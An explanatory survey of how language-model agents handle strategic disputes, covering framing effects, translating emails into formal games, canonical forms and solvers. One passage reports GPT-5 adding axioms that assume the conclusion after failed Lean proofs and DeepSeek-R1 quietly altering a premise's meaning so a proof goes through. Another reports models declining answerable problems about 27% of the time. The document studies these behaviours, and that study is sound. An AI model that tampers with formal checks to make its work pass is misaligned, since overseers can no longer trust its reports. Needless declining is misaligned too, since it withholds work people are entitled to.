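Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, tested 82 models from 11 families on two wordings of the same decision, with 20 trials per model for each wording. In the first wording, everyone alive must choose A or B. Those who choose A survive, and those who choose B die if fewer than half of all people choose B. In the second wording, those who choose B die if more than half choose A, and everyone survives if more than half choose B. The models chose B in 4.3% of trials with the first wording and 68.8% with the second.

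Llama models went from 0% to 85% and Mistral models from 0% to 100%. The three DeepSeek models moved only from 25% to 35%, which was not statistically significant. B rose from 0.3% to 25.4% in trials with visible reasoning and from 5.4% to 81.1% in the others. That comparison was exploratory, and a difference between the models in the two groups could explain part of the gap.

The two prompts don't match perfectly, because the second doesn't specify what happens in an exact tie and leaves readers to infer that choosing A is always safe. A tie among all living people is too unlikely to account for a shift of 64.5 points, but the lack of an explicit guarantee that A is safe may account for some of it. The wording could also change a model's beliefs about how other people will vote. Those beliefs give a purely selfish agent no reason to choose B, since A is safe however others vote, but they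 could matter to an agent that wants to save those who choose B.

The evidence is also weaker than the number of trials suggests. Wang and Zhang set the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, to 0.1, so 20 trials of one model often give nearly the same answer 20 times. The result is broad because it covers 82 models, but estimates for families of only three or four models are much less certain.

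### Assigned identities

Giving an agent a role can lead it to act against its payoffs even when the prompt lists them in full. In *When Identity Overrides Incentives*, Manoranjan and Gaikwad (2026) had four agents play an industrialist, a government, an activist and a citizen in 53 environmental scenarios. They varied whether the agents received a description of their role's motives and whether they saw the payoff table. In 12 of the scenarios, it was an equilibrium for everyone to take the environmentally harmful action, but not for everyone to take the green one. Each of four small open models played each of these scenarios five times per condition.

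Agents with personas almost never reached the harmful equilibrium, even when they could see the payoffs. Without personas and with visible payoffs, Qwen2.5-7B reached it in 65% of runs and Qwen2.5-32B in 90%. Removing the personas had no such effect when the payoffs stayed hidden.

This isn't a clean test of payoff-equivalent framings, because a persona that describes what an activist wants also gives information about the activist's payoffs. If the persona conflicts with the table, the agent has to decide which to follow, so the designer should settle that in the instructions. The 90% also doesn't prove that the larger Qwen model read the table correctly. In the scenarios with a green equilibrium, showing the payoffs to agents without personas cut the model's equilibrium rate from 96.1% to 16.6%, so some of its success in the other 12 scenarios may come from a general shift towards self-interested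 choices.

### Invariance is not competence

An agent that always picks the same action gets a perfect robustness score without reading the payoffs. GPT-3.5 came close to this in the older data, where it scored 0.97, the highest of the three models, mainly because it seldom cooperated in either setting. It defected in 81% of the business runs of the Prisoner's Delight, even though cooperating in that game gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does. Among the models that Manoranjan and Gaikwad tested, Llama-3.1-8B changed least across conditions, but it never reached an equilibrium in the 12 scenarios where the harmful outcome was stable.

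Oesterheld and colleagues ran into the same problem with threats. In early trials, some models never gave in, so they trivially treated default and surrogate threats alike. Others gave in to pointless threats as often as to real ones. The researchers rewrote the basic prompt to get more varied behaviour and added a check that the agent refuses to give in to threats such as one to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas.

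The more general safeguard is a second measure, payoff sensitivity, which shows whether the agent's choices change when the payoffs give it a reason to change them. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues propose one version but report no results for it. Let Δ be the expected payoff from cooperating minus that from defecting, divided by the game's payoff range, on the assumption that the other player cooperates half the time. They model the agent's choice as

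Pr(cooperate) = e^(λΔ) / (1 + e^(λΔ))

and find the λ that fits the observed rate, within limits of 0 and 20. At λ = 0 the agent chooses as if by tossing a coin, and the larger λ is, the more reliably it picks the action that pays more.

In their Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating pays 5 or 2 and defecting pays 10 or 3, depending on the other player's choice. The average payoffs are 3.5 for cooperating and 6.5 for defecting, and the payoffs have a range of 8, so Δ = (3.5 − 6.5)/8 = −0.375. GPT-4 never cooperated in the 300 business runs, which gives a λ of about 17 after a small correction to avoid dividing by zero. In the friends setting it cooperated 296 times, which gives a λ of 0.

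The test needs games with different best actions, because an agent that always defects would also get a λ of about 17 here. In the Prisoner's Delight, where Δ is +0.375, the same agent gets a λ of 0. For Bob's agent, a designer could vary the cost of conceding. If the agent counts each threat as a $300 loss and expects Alice to follow through, it should concede far more often when leaving the market costs $200 than when it costs $400. At each cost, it should concede to both threats at the same rate.

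## Translating a described situation into a formal game

Canonical forms and solvers both require an explicit game, but an agent that reads emails starts with text. Formalisation turns that text into a game. In the systems below, a language model, called the translator, does most of the formalisation.

### From a message to a game tree

Take Alice's threat to advertise against Bob's business unless he leaves the market. To turn her email into a game tree, a translator has to settle five things:

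1. **Players.** Alice and Bob's agent make decisions. Bob's agent doesn't know whether Alice is bluffing, and the usual way to represent this is an extra player called chance, which moves with fixed probabilities.
2. **Moves.** Chance makes Alice serious or a bluffer. The agent then concedes or refuses.
3. **Information.** The agent can't tell a serious Alice from a bluffer. The two positions therefore belong to one information set, a group of positions that a player cannot distinguish.
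4. **Outcomes.** Bob leaves the market, or the advertisements run, or nothing happens.
5. **Payoffs.** On the figures used earlier, these outcomes are worth −$200, −$300 and $0 to Bob, and $200, −$100 and $0 to Alice.

If Alice is serious 80% of the time, refusing costs Bob $240 on average and conceding costs him $200, so the agent should concede. If the translator skips the third step and gives each position its own information set, the best plan in the resulting tree is to concede if Alice is serious and refuse if she is bluffing, at an average cost of $160. The agent can't carry out this plan, because it doesn't know whether she is serious. A solver would still accept the tree, because it is well formed.

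The translator writes the game in a formal language, and a program checks it, for instance by confirming that a player has the same moves available at every position in an information set. If the check fails, the translator gets the error message and tries again. This catches malformed games, but not well-formed games that differ from the situation in the email.

### GameInterpreter

In *From Natural Language to Extensive-Form Game Representations*, Deng, Wang and Savani (2025) found information sets to be the main obstacle. Their system, GameInterpreter, handles these first. It writes its game trees in pygambit, the Python interface to Gambit, a widely used program for analysing games.

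In the first stage, the language model receives the description, documentation and three worked examples of how to find information sets. It writes only the commands that group positions a player cannot tell apart, with its reasoning as comments in the code. If every player can see everything, it writes a comment saying so. In the second stage, the model receives the description again along with its earlier answer, and writes code for the whole tree. If the code fails to run, GameInterpreter returns the error message to the model up to three times, with advice on common mistakes.

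Deng and colleagues tested the system on 18 games, each with one description, and generated five trees per game. These are the results for GPT-4o, the best of their three models. Both versions include the error messages:

| Games | Version | At least one tree right | All five trees right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 with hidden information | Without the first stage | 2 | 1 |
| 11 with hidden information | Full system | 11 | 4 |
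| 7 without hidden information | Without the first stage | 7 | 5 |
| 7 without hidden information | Full system | 7 | 7 |

With the full system, GPT-4o produced at least one correct tree for every game, but all five trees were correct for only 11 of the 18 games. (One of the paper's tables gives 12, but its rows sum to 11.) Summing the results across games gives 75 correct trees out of 90, or 83%, which is the relevant rate for an agent that acts on a single translation. All 15 errors were in games with hidden information, where 27% of the trees were wrong. These games are also small, and the largest, a poker game with three cards, has 25 decision points.

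The second test used 112 descriptions from earlier work, nearly all of games in which two players choose simultaneously between two actions. GameInterpreter translated 102 of them correctly at the first attempt and the other 10 at the second. Deng and colleagues judged correctness by hand, and the procedure stopped at the first correct translation. A deployed agent has nobody to tell it that its first translation runs but is wrong, so the 91% from first attempts is a better guide to its accuracy than the final 100%.

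### Games as logic programs

The 112 descriptions come from *Autoformalization of Game Descriptions using Large Language Models* (Mensfelt, Stathis and Trencsenyi, 2024), which uses Prolog, a language in which a program consists of facts and rules. The researchers wrote the rules common to all games themselves, such as how play passes from one situation to the next and what stays true after a move. GPT-4o had to supply only what was particular to each game, including the players, the legal moves and the payoffs.

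The prompt included a finished translation of the Prisoner's Dilemma as an example. Without it, GPT-4o produced unusable code in which a player could move twice in a row. With it, 108 of 110 programs for simultaneous games were valid Prolog on the first attempt.

A valid program can still have the wrong payoffs, so the researchers also checked by hand whether the programs matched the descriptions. GPT-4o translated all ten textbook descriptions correctly. The other 100 descriptions were newly invented disputes and dilemmas from business, politics, war and social life. GPT-4o got 90% of these right when the text gave numerical payoffs and 83% when it didn't. Most errors were misplaced payoffs. The percentages exclude five descriptions that turned out to be incomplete or ambiguous, the kind most likely to cause problems for a deployed agent.

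*Generative Agents for Multi-Agent Autoformalization of Interaction Scenarios* (Mensfelt, Stathis and Trencsenyi, 2024) describes a later system in which the same team automated the check. A generated program plays against a copy of itself, and the system compares the payoffs for each combination of moves with the correct ones. If the correct payoffs are unknown but the type of game is known, the system checks their order instead. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, defecting against a cooperator must give a higher payoff than mutual cooperation. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each translated about 77% of 110 descriptions correctly.

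Both checks require a known correct answer. An agent in a new dispute doesn't know whether it faces a Prisoner's Dilemma or Chicken, and it translates the dispute to find out. The order of the payoffs also doesn't show how large the differences between them are. The versions of Chicken with crash payoffs of −9 and −999 would both pass, although players dare far less often in the randomised equilibrium of the second.

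Translation can also help check a model's arithmetic. In *Towards Logically Sound Natural Language Reasoning with Logic-Enhanced Language Model Agents* (Mensfelt, Stathis and Trencsenyi, 2024), one model reasons about a payoff table in words, a second turns its claims into Prolog queries, and the first gets a correction whenever a query fails. The first model can reject the correction, because the second may have mistranslated the claim. This method would catch an agent that treats 3 as higher than 5, but it doesn't check the table itself.

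### Games as executable programs

For larger games, a program that simulates the rules is more compact than a tree that lists every position. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the rules of a game and records of five randomly played games, and asked it for a Python program that computes the legal moves, the result of each move, what each player sees and the final rewards. Each recorded step was an automatic test of whether the program predicted the same result, and the model revised its code until the program passed every test or the attempts ran out.

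This worked for all five games without hidden information. Lehrach and colleagues also tried five games with hidden information, using records that revealed it. The programs predicted at least 98% of new steps correctly in four of these games, but only about three-quarters in gin rummy, probably because its scoring has several stages.

A program can pass all its tests and still be wrong, as happened in one of the games, a bargaining game. Lehrach and colleagues repeated the experiment with records that contained only what one player could see, so they could test only whether the program's reconstruction of the hidden events fitted that player's observations. The bargaining programs passed all these tests on the five recorded games, but only 67% on new ones. When the records included the hidden information, the figure for new games had been 100%.

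An agent in a one-off dispute has a harder task, since it has no records of earlier plays to test against. Those records also include the rewards, so the model doesn't have to infer how much the players value an outcome, as the agent would. More recent work still starts from written rules. In *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) have language models write code that guesses the hidden state of a game. An automatic check rejects code that reads an opponent's hidden information. A similar check on a translated game could catch the tree in which Bob's agent knows whether Alice is bluffing.

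### A valid translation can be unfaithful

Most of these translation results come from outdated models, so current error rates are probably lower. But better models can also make errors that are harder to notice. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) tested GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 for such errors on 303 logic problems rather than games. The models had to translate premises and a conclusion from English into Lean 4, a formal language with a program that checks proofs, and then prove or disprove the conclusion. Lean can confirm that the proof follows from the axioms, but not that the axioms match the English.

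When one model did everything in a single pass, the researchers found no sign that it systematically distorted the translation to make a proof succeed, as they had suspected it would. Even when the prompt specified which answer to prove, a model usually reported failure rather than force a proof. When free to choose, the models gave no definite answer to 27–43% of the problems, and 94–98% of their definite answers were correct.

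Kim and colleagues then split the task in two. The model first wrote the axioms and the conclusion, then had to prove or disprove the conclusion without changing either. GPT-5 still added axioms in 107 of 909 runs, and in more than half of those it assumed the conclusion. It tended to add axioms after failed proof attempts. The additions were easy to detect by comparing the axioms before and after.

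DeepSeek-R1 hardly ever changed the axioms at the second stage, but it made errors earlier. In one problem, the premise was that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion was that it won the most at the last summer Olympics. A proof needs a further premise linking Tokyo to the last summer Olympics. DeepSeek-R1 translated the original premise as if it were already about the last Olympics, so the conclusion followed without the further premise. The axioms were the same before and after the proof, and a language model that Kim and colleagues used as a judge missed the change of meaning.

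If a bargaining system stores the game before solving it and rejects later edits, the agent can't adjust the payoffs to suit a decision it already favours. However, this doesn't correct payoffs that were wrong from the start.

### Two wordings of one dispute

So far, a translation has counted as wrong if it contradicts the text. But a text that leaves out payoffs is consistent with many games, and a translator has to pick one. Deng and colleagues therefore accepted any numbers in the right order when a description only ranked the payoffs.

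One of their own descriptions, of a firm deciding whether to enter a market, omits what the firm earns by staying out. Suppose the firm would earn 2 by entering, because the incumbent would then share the market. A game tree that gives the firm 0 for staying out and one that gives it 3 are both consistent with the description, but the firm should enter in the first and stay out in the second.

A person who fills such a gap draws on experience and on the tone of the text, and so does a language model, in its own way. Consider two accounts of one dispute:

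- *Northgate and Harlow make garden tools. Each believes that the other has copied one of its patented designs. Each has until Friday to file a claim or let the matter drop. If only one files, the other will pay a settlement. If both file, both claims will go to trial.*
- *Toolmakers Northgate and Harlow each accuse the other of stealing a patented design. Each has until Friday to strike or back down. If only one strikes, the other will have to pay up. If both strike, they will fight it out in court.*

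The players, the actions and their consequences are the same in both, and neither account gives any amounts. Suppose that a translator reads the first as a disagreement between reasonable firms, for whom a trial would be the worst result. It puts the settlement at $100,000 and the cost of a trial at $300,000 for each firm, which gives this table, in units of $100,000:

| | File | Drop |
|---|---|---|
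| **File** | −3, −3 | 1, −1 |
| **Drop** | −1, 1 | 0, 0 |

The second account is about theft and backing down, so the same translator assumes that giving in would be the worst result. It puts the settlement at $300,000 and the cost of a trial at $200,000 each:

| | Strike | Back down |
|---|---|---|
| **Strike** | −2, −2 | 3, −3 |
| **Back down** | −3, 3 | 0, 0 |

The first table is a game of Chicken. If one firm is sure to file, the other does better to drop its claim. In the randomised equilibrium, each files with probability 1/3. The second table is a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which striking is better whatever the other firm does.

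A single comparison separates the two games. Let *s* be the settlement and *c* the cost of a trial to each firm, and let *p* be the probability that the other firm files. Filing then beats dropping by

*s* − *cp*

If *c* is smaller than *s*, this is positive for every *p*, so each firm should file. If *c* is larger than *s*, each firm files with probability *s*/*c* in the randomised equilibrium. Neither account shows which is larger, so the solution depends on the translator's guess, which in this example depends on the account's tone.

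The framing effect now arises in the translator. Neither putting the tables in canonical form nor solving each one perfectly can remove it, because the tables aren't isomorphic. The agent treats equivalent games alike when it starts from a table, but when it starts from an email, it files a third of the time under one wording and always under the other, a robustness score of only 0.54. If the first table has the true payoffs and both firms' agents read the second account, both file and each firm loses $300,000, compared with an expected loss of about $33,000 each in the randomised equilibrium of the true game.

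These accounts and numbers are invented, but the results on logic programs suggest the problem is real, since GPT-4o made more errors when the text had no numerical payoffs. Experiments that state the payoffs in the prompt can't detect this problem. *Framing the Game* (2025) points out that Lorè and Heydari gave their models the payoff matrix directly, which signals that the task is a game. Their results therefore show what a model does with known payoffs, but not which payoffs it would have inferred.

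The same problem can undo a surrogate goal. If Alice threatens to burn $100 of her own money, a translator working from her email alone may reasonably put Bob's loss at zero. A solver would then refuse to give in to any such threat, even though Bob told his agent to treat the burning as a $300 loss. Bob's payoffs should therefore come from his standing instructions, which stay the same however Alice words her message.

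### Checking a translation without an answer key

An agent can check its translation by paraphrasing the description several times, formalising each version separately and comparing the resulting games. The comparison must treat games as the same if they differ only in the order of actions or the scale of payoffs. It should start with the players, moves and information sets, because an error there makes the payoffs hard to compare. Small payoff differences matter only if they change what the agent should do.

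Suppose that each paraphrase has a 20% chance of producing one particular wrong game, independently of the others. All five paraphrases will then produce the wrong game about three times in 10,000. An agent that proceeds only when all five match will stop 67% of the time because they disagree. If it goes with the majority, it never has to stop, but it will use the wrong game about 6% of the time.

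Real errors are unlikely to be independent. If all five paraphrases start from a hostile email and keep its tone, the translator may produce the same Prisoner's Dilemma five times. The paraphrases should therefore include both friendlier and more hostile versions, and vary any other features the designer has classed as irrelevant. Translating the same text repeatedly is a weaker check, but it can still expose an unstable translation. In four of the 18 games, GPT-4o with the full GameInterpreter got only two of five trees right. A majority vote could easily have chosen a wrong tree in those games, but disagreement among the five trees would have been a warning.

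Kim and colleagues used another comparison that a designer could adapt. They asked a model to prove a conclusion true and, in a separate run, to prove it false. If both proofs succeeded, there was an error in a translation or in the problem itself. In one of their two sets of problems, most such cases came from contradictory premises or wrong labels in the data. For the patent dispute, the agent could ask for one game consistent with the text in which filing is always best, and another in which it isn't. If both exist, the agent needs more information than the text gives to decide whether to file.

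**Asking for missing payoffs.** The agent only needs to ask its principal for information that could affect its recommendation. In the patent dispute, it should first ask whether a trial would cost more than the settlement. If it would cost less, the agent should file, and the exact amounts don't matter. If the principal expects a trial to cost between two and four times the settlement, the filing probability in the randomised equilibrium lies between 1/4 and 1/2, and the agent can decide whether a more precise figure is worth asking for. It also needs an estimate of the other firm's costs, and that firm may have reasons to mislead it. If the agent records whether each number came from the text, the principal or a guess, it can see which parts of a recommendation depend on guesses.

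The agent should ask the same questions however the email is worded. Otherwise, it may act on the principal's figures under one wording and on its own guesses under another. If a language model still makes the final choice, stated payoffs can also influence that choice. In *GT-HarmBench*, models given 490 Prisoner's Dilemmas as payoffs without a story chose the equilibrium action 91% of the time on average.

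If the translations still disagree and nobody can supply the payoffs, the agent can decline to formalise the dispute and refer it to its principal. But models can also decline unnecessarily. Every problem in one of the two sets that Kim and colleagues used had a definite answer, yet both models declined to give one about 27% of the time when they were free to choose.

When a dispute has a deadline, abstaining is also a move, because Northgate drops its claim if its agent is still waiting for an answer on Friday. The designer therefore has to choose a fallback action in advance, and should measure how often the agent abstains under each wording. If hostile emails make it abstain more often than polite ones, the wording still affects which claims Northgate files.

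## Putting the game in canonical form and deciding from it

Once the agent has a table it trusts, ordinary code can do almost everything else. The language model chooses once, from a table without names or a story, and the code translates that choice into an action in the real dispute.

### The algorithm

For a game with finitely many players and actions, the steps are:

1. **Delete what the equivalence ignores.** Discard the story and the action names. If the designer has decided that strictly dominated actions are irrelevant, remove those too, and repeat until none is left. The order of removal doesn't affect what remains.
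2. **Rescale.** Replace each payoff *v* with (*v* − lowest)/(highest − lowest), using that player's own lowest and highest payoffs in the remaining table. A player whose payoffs are all equal gets 0 everywhere.
3. **Order the players and actions.** Keep the players in a fixed order. For each action, list the payoffs it can give its own player, from highest to lowest. Compare two lists number by number, and put the action with the higher number at the first difference first. If two lists are identical, try every order of the tied actions, and choose between the resulting tables in the same way, cell by cell.
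4. **Assign neutral labels.** Call the actions A, B, C and so on, and store which real action each label stands for.
5. **Decide.** Give the model this table and nothing else, in a fixed prompt and a fresh conversation.
6. **Map back.** Look up the real action behind the label that the model chose.

If the equivalence allows players to change places, the code runs the third step for each order of the players and picks one of the resulting tables by the same comparison. Safe Pareto improvements don't need this, because each player is the same person or company in both games, so Sauerberg and Oesterheld keep the players fixed.

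The code has to delete strictly dominated actions before it rescales the payoffs, because the highest or lowest payoff may occur only when someone plays a deleted action. In an example from Sauerberg and Oesterheld, two countries dispute a seaway opened by melting ice. Each can claim all of it or only the disputed part, and can send its navy or make an announcement. Claiming all of it is strictly dominated, so the code deletes those actions. In the game that remains, a country gets 5 if it alone sends its navy, 2 if neither does, 0 if only the other does and −10 if both do. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, these payoffs become 1, 0.8, 0.667 and 0. If the code had rescaled the full table first, with payoffs from −50 to 10, they would have become 0.917, 0.867, 0.833 and 0.667.

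The countries can instead agree to play the game on paper. Each writes down a move, and the two moves select a lottery over real outcomes. The expected payoffs of this paper game are 5, 3.2, 2 and −4, which rescale to 1, 0.8, 0.667 and 0, the same canonical payoffs as in the real game. Agents that decide from the canonical form will therefore play the paper game as they would have played the real one, and neither country does worse in any outcome.

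### Two versions of Chicken

Here is a game of Chicken with payoffs of 7, 6, 2 and 0:

| | Dare | Swerve |
|---|---|---|
| **Dare** | 0, 0 | 7, 2 |
| **Swerve** | 2, 7 | 6, 6 |

And here is a price dispute between two firms, with the actions in the opposite order and payoffs of 75, 65, 25 and 5:

| | Give way | Hold firm |
|---|---|---|
| **Give way** | 65, 65 | 25, 75 |
| **Hold firm** | 75, 25 | 5, 5 |

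Neither game has a dominated action. In the first, the code divides each payoff by 7. In the second, it subtracts 5 and divides by 70. Both sets of payoffs become 1, 0.857, 0.286 and 0. Daring can give its player 1 or 0, and swerving 0.857 or 0.286, so daring comes first. Holding firm comes first in the price dispute for the same reason. Both games end up as this table:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
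| **A** | 0, 0 | 1, 0.286 |
| **B** | 0.286, 1 | 0.857, 0.857 |

If the model chooses A 30% of the time, the agent dares 30% of the time in the first game and holds firm 30% of the time in the second. The code should calculate with exact fractions and round only at the end, so that 6/7 and 60/70 always print as the same number.

### Why the wording cannot affect the choice

Suppose the translation is correct and the code has no ties to break. The proof of invariance then takes two lines:

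1. Equivalent games have the same canonical form, so a decision rule that sees only this form gives each label the same probability in both games.
2. Each label stands for matching actions in the two games, so matching actions have the same probability after the code maps them back.

The second line relies on Ham's proof that isomorphisms can be reversed and combined. The map from the first game to the canonical form and then to the second game is therefore also an isomorphism.

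The proof fails if anything else reaches the model. If Alice's email is still in the conversation when the model sees the table, her tone can influence the choice. Her tone can also influence it if a model that later writes the reply to Alice can revise the decision.

### How hard the ordering step is

Two games are isomorphic exactly when their canonical forms are identical, so computing the forms is at least as hard as deciding whether two games are isomorphic. *The Complexity of game isomorphism* (Gabarró Vallès, García and Serna Iglesias) showed that, for games written out as tables, deciding this is equivalent to graph isomorphism, the problem of deciding whether two networks are the same apart from the names of their points. No known algorithm solves graph isomorphism in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the input's size.

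The original hardness proof needed four players. *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) showed that two are enough. In its construction, each player picks a point in a network, and the payoffs depend on whether the two points are the same, linked or unlinked. Matching the actions of two such games then means matching the points of two networks. Sauerberg and Oesterheld found the same difficulty in checking whether a given promise to give up certain actions is a safe Pareto improvement.

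These results concern how the work grows as games get larger. For *N* players with *m*₁, *m*₂, …, *m*_N actions, there are *m*₁! × *m*₂! × … × *m*_N! orders of the actions, and *N*! times as many if the players can change places:

| Game | Orders with players fixed | Orders if players can change places |
|---|---|---|
| 2 players, 2 actions each | 4 | 8 |
| 2 players, 3 actions each | 36 | 72 |
| 3 players, 3 actions each | 216 | 1,296 |
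| 2 players, 5 actions each | 14,400 | 28,800 |
| 2 players, 10 actions each | 1.3 × 10¹³ | 2.6 × 10¹³ |

A laptop can try every order for the first four rows within seconds. Even when each player has ten actions, comparing the lists of payoffs usually determines most of the order, so the code only has to search among the ties. Adding players is less of a problem than adding actions. Tewolde and colleagues prove that if the number of actions per player has a fixed limit, the time needed is polynomial in the size of the payoff table, which grows exponentially with the number of players.

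The difficulty is more likely to matter for games that the translator writes as programs, because the code would have to write out the whole table before sorting it, and the table may be too large. Gabarró Vallès and colleagues show that comparing games directly from such compact descriptions leads to different problems, such as deciding whether two logical circuits are isomorphic.

### Near-tied payoffs

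Payoffs in a real dispute are estimates, and a small change in one can produce a very different canonical form. In the patent dispute between Northgate and Harlow, the settlement is $100,000. If the translator estimates that a trial would cost each firm $95,000, filing is better whatever the other firm does, so the code deletes the option of dropping the claim and the agent files. If the estimate is $105,000, neither action is dominated and the model receives a full game of Chicken.

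The recommended strategy barely changes, from always filing to filing 95% of the time in the randomised equilibrium, but the model's behaviour could change much more. Most of the models in *GT-HarmBench* usually chose the safe action when given Chicken as a bare table, so a $10,000 difference in an estimate might move Northgate's agent from always filing to usually dropping the claim.

A small error can also reverse the order of two actions. Suppose two agents get nothing unless they choose the same file format. Each gets 12.1 if both choose format X and 12 if both choose format Y. The first agent's translator estimates these payoffs correctly, but the second's puts X at 11.9. Each agent's code gives the label A to the format with the higher estimated payoff, and each agent picks A. The first agent therefore chooses X and the second chooses Y, so both get nothing.

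Tewolde and colleagues discuss a game with four colours in which matching on red pays 10 and matching on the others pays 11.9, 12 and 12.1. They cite van Damme's argument that even slight uncertainty about the payoffs may be enough reason for both players to choose red. Aiming for one of the other colours pays more than red only if the players would match more than about five times in six.

No ordering rule can avoid this problem. Swapping the payoffs of formats X and Y gives an isomorphic game, so an invariant agent that always picks X when X has the slightly higher payoff must always pick Y when Y does. As the payoffs move from one case to the other, the agent must either jump from X to Y or pass through a point where it picks each half the time. *Equivariant Frames and the Impossibility of Continuous Canonicalization* (2024) has a related result for sets of points that can be rotated and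 reflected. Once a set has more points than dimensions, no canonical form changes smoothly with the input.

Near-ties may be common when a language model supplies the payoffs, because it tends to use round numbers. GPT-5.1 wrote the payoffs for the 379 Chicken scenarios in *GT-HarmBench*. In a third of them, the total payoff was the same whether both players swerved or only one did. In 69%, the two totals differed by at most a tenth of the payoff range. An agent that maximises the total could switch between these outcomes because of a rounding error.

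Rounding the payoffs before sorting them removes some near-ties but creates new ones at the rounding boundaries. A better check is to vary each estimate within its plausible error, rerun the whole procedure and see whether the real action changes. If it does, the agent should ask for a better figure or treat the actions as tied.

### Symmetric games

Exact ties cause a different problem. In the original version of the colour game, yellow, blue and green each pay 12 and red pays 10. The code can list the three higher-paying colours in any order and get the same table, so the payoffs can't determine which colour gets which label. If the code uses the order in the email, the wording affects the choice again. If each agent's code orders the three at random, the agents match on one of them a third of the time, for an expected payoff of 4, so they do better to choose red and get 10.

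Safe Pareto improvements allow some arbitrary choices here, because it is enough for the agents to follow any one isomorphism. Both agents can choose blue in one version and green in the other. But if only one agent changes colour, a match becomes a mismatch, and no isomorphism maps one to the other. The agents therefore have to break ties in the same way, for example by using a numbered list of options in a contract that both have signed.

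*GT-HarmBench* shows that a shared order can help copies of a model coordinate. In its coordination scenarios, two copies matched 18 percentage points more often when they saw a bare table with "Action A" and "Action B" than when they read the story, probably because both could settle on the same label. In a separate test with stories and payoffs, randomizing the order of the options reduced matching by 10.5 points on average.

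A tie between two of a player's actions is harmless if both give everyone the same payoffs whatever the others do, because the player can swap them without affecting anyone. Tewolde and colleagues show that a program can find these duplicates quickly. Ties cause trouble when several players would have to swap their actions together. If the rule also lets players change places, the two drivers in Chicken are tied as well.

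Even the troublesome ties matter much less when the game is repeated. Tewolde and colleagues describe a strategy for the colour game in which each player starts by choosing at random among the three better colours. After a match, both repeat their choice. After a mismatch, each either repeats its own last colour or copies the other's, with equal probability. Each new attempt succeeds half the time, so the players mismatch in only 4/3 rounds on average, however long they play. This works only if the code keeps the same labels from round to round, since the agents have to recognise the colours they chose before.

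### A bare table changes how models play

Canonicalisation gives equivalent games the same presentation, but that presentation can influence the model. *GT-HarmBench* contains 1,535 scenarios about risks from AI, each written as a story with matching payoffs. Welfare-maximising play in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken fell by an average of 10.6 points across 14 models when they saw explicit payoffs.

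Individual models varied widely around the average. Welfare-maximising play fell by 15 to 30 points in the GPT-5 family, Gemini 3 Flash and two small open models. It barely changed in Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, and it rose in Grok 4.1 Fast.

Removing the stories altogether, which is closer to what canonicalisation does, had a much larger effect in some games. These are the average changes from the story to the bare table, in percentage points:

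| Game | Outcomes that maximise total welfare | Equilibrium outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | −47 | +62 |
| Chicken | +2 | −3 |
| Battle of the Sexes | −23 | −24 |
| Stag Hunt | −11 | −4 |
| Coordination | +18 | +18 |

In Battle of the Sexes, both players want to match but prefer different options. In Stag Hunt, a risky action gives the highest payoff if both players choose it, and a safe action protects a player whose partner doesn't take the risk. Play differed most between stories and bare tables in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where two copies of Claude 4.5 Opus both cooperated in 98% of the stories and none of the tables. An agent that always decides from a bare table may therefore be consistent but cooperate much less.

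Some of this loss comes from the payoffs. In one scenario, two psychiatrists running the same drug trial must choose between explaining every risk to patients and rushing them into signing. The table has payoffs for the psychiatrists but none for the patients. If a principal cares about the patients, the translator should include that in the principal's payoffs. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, a psychiatrist who counts the harm from rushing patients as a loss of more than 1 does better by explaining the risks, whatever the other does. The corrected table would favour explaining the risks however the scenario is worded.

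The 10.6-point fall comes from the method itself, probably because explicit payoffs made the models reason more selfishly, which is also how the researchers interpret the result. Missing payoffs can't explain the fall, because the models in that comparison still had the whole story. The models are also unlikely to have misjudged the payoffs before they saw the numbers. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 identified the type of game correctly about 96% of the time in a separate test, so they probably understood most of the stories.

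Han and colleagues showed in their payoff-scaling experiment that even the choice of scale can matter. A table that runs from 0 to 100 is just as canonical as one that runs from 0 to 1, but a model may play it differently. The designer should therefore test several formats on games where the principal's preferred action is clear, then use the best one for every game.

If the payoffs in the table are right and both principals are selfish, each agent has a good reason to defect, although both principals would be better off if both agents cooperated. A story that makes both agents cooperate would help both principals, but either could gain by replacing its agent with one that ignores the story. A binding agreement that changes the payoffs is a more reliable solution.

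### Averaging over relabelings

Alternatively, the code can show the model the rescaled table in every possible order with fresh labels, map each answer back to the original action and average the choice probabilities. Isomorphic games produce the same set of tables, so they produce the same average. Averaging also cancels out any preference for the first option, which a canonical form doesn't do. If a model picks the first of two actions 80% of the time whatever the payoffs are, a canonical form gives 80% to the action that sorts first, while averaging gives each action 50%.

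The number of calls is the number of orders times the number of samples per order. With 20 samples per order and the players fixed, a game with two actions each takes 80 calls, and one with five actions each takes 288,000. But an agent that only needs to act once can pick an order at random and make a single call. It then chooses each action with exactly the averaged probability, though one call isn't enough to estimate those probabilities.

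Averaging also avoids the jump when two nearly tied payoffs swap order, provided the model's probabilities change smoothly with the payoffs. But it gives tied actions equal probability, so two agents that average separately will often mismatch in a coordination game. A shared tie-breaking rule would let them match.

The code could also combine the two methods. *A Canonicalization Perspective on Invariant and Equivariant Learning* (2024) allows an input to have several canonical forms when no single one exists. When payoffs are nearly tied, the code could average over only the orders that the estimates can't separate. In the colour game with payoffs of 11.9, 12, 12.1 and 10, it would list the three better colours in each possible order, using the same order for both players. This takes six tables instead of 576.

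## Handing the decision to a solver

A canonical form gives the language model a neutral table but leaves it to choose the action, whereas a solver makes that choice itself. The language model writes the dispute as a game, the solver computes a strategy from the payoffs, and the language model carries out the strategy in words. The solver does not receive the story or use the action names, so the wording of a dispute can affect the strategy only by changing the game that the language model writes.

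### Why take the calculation away from the model

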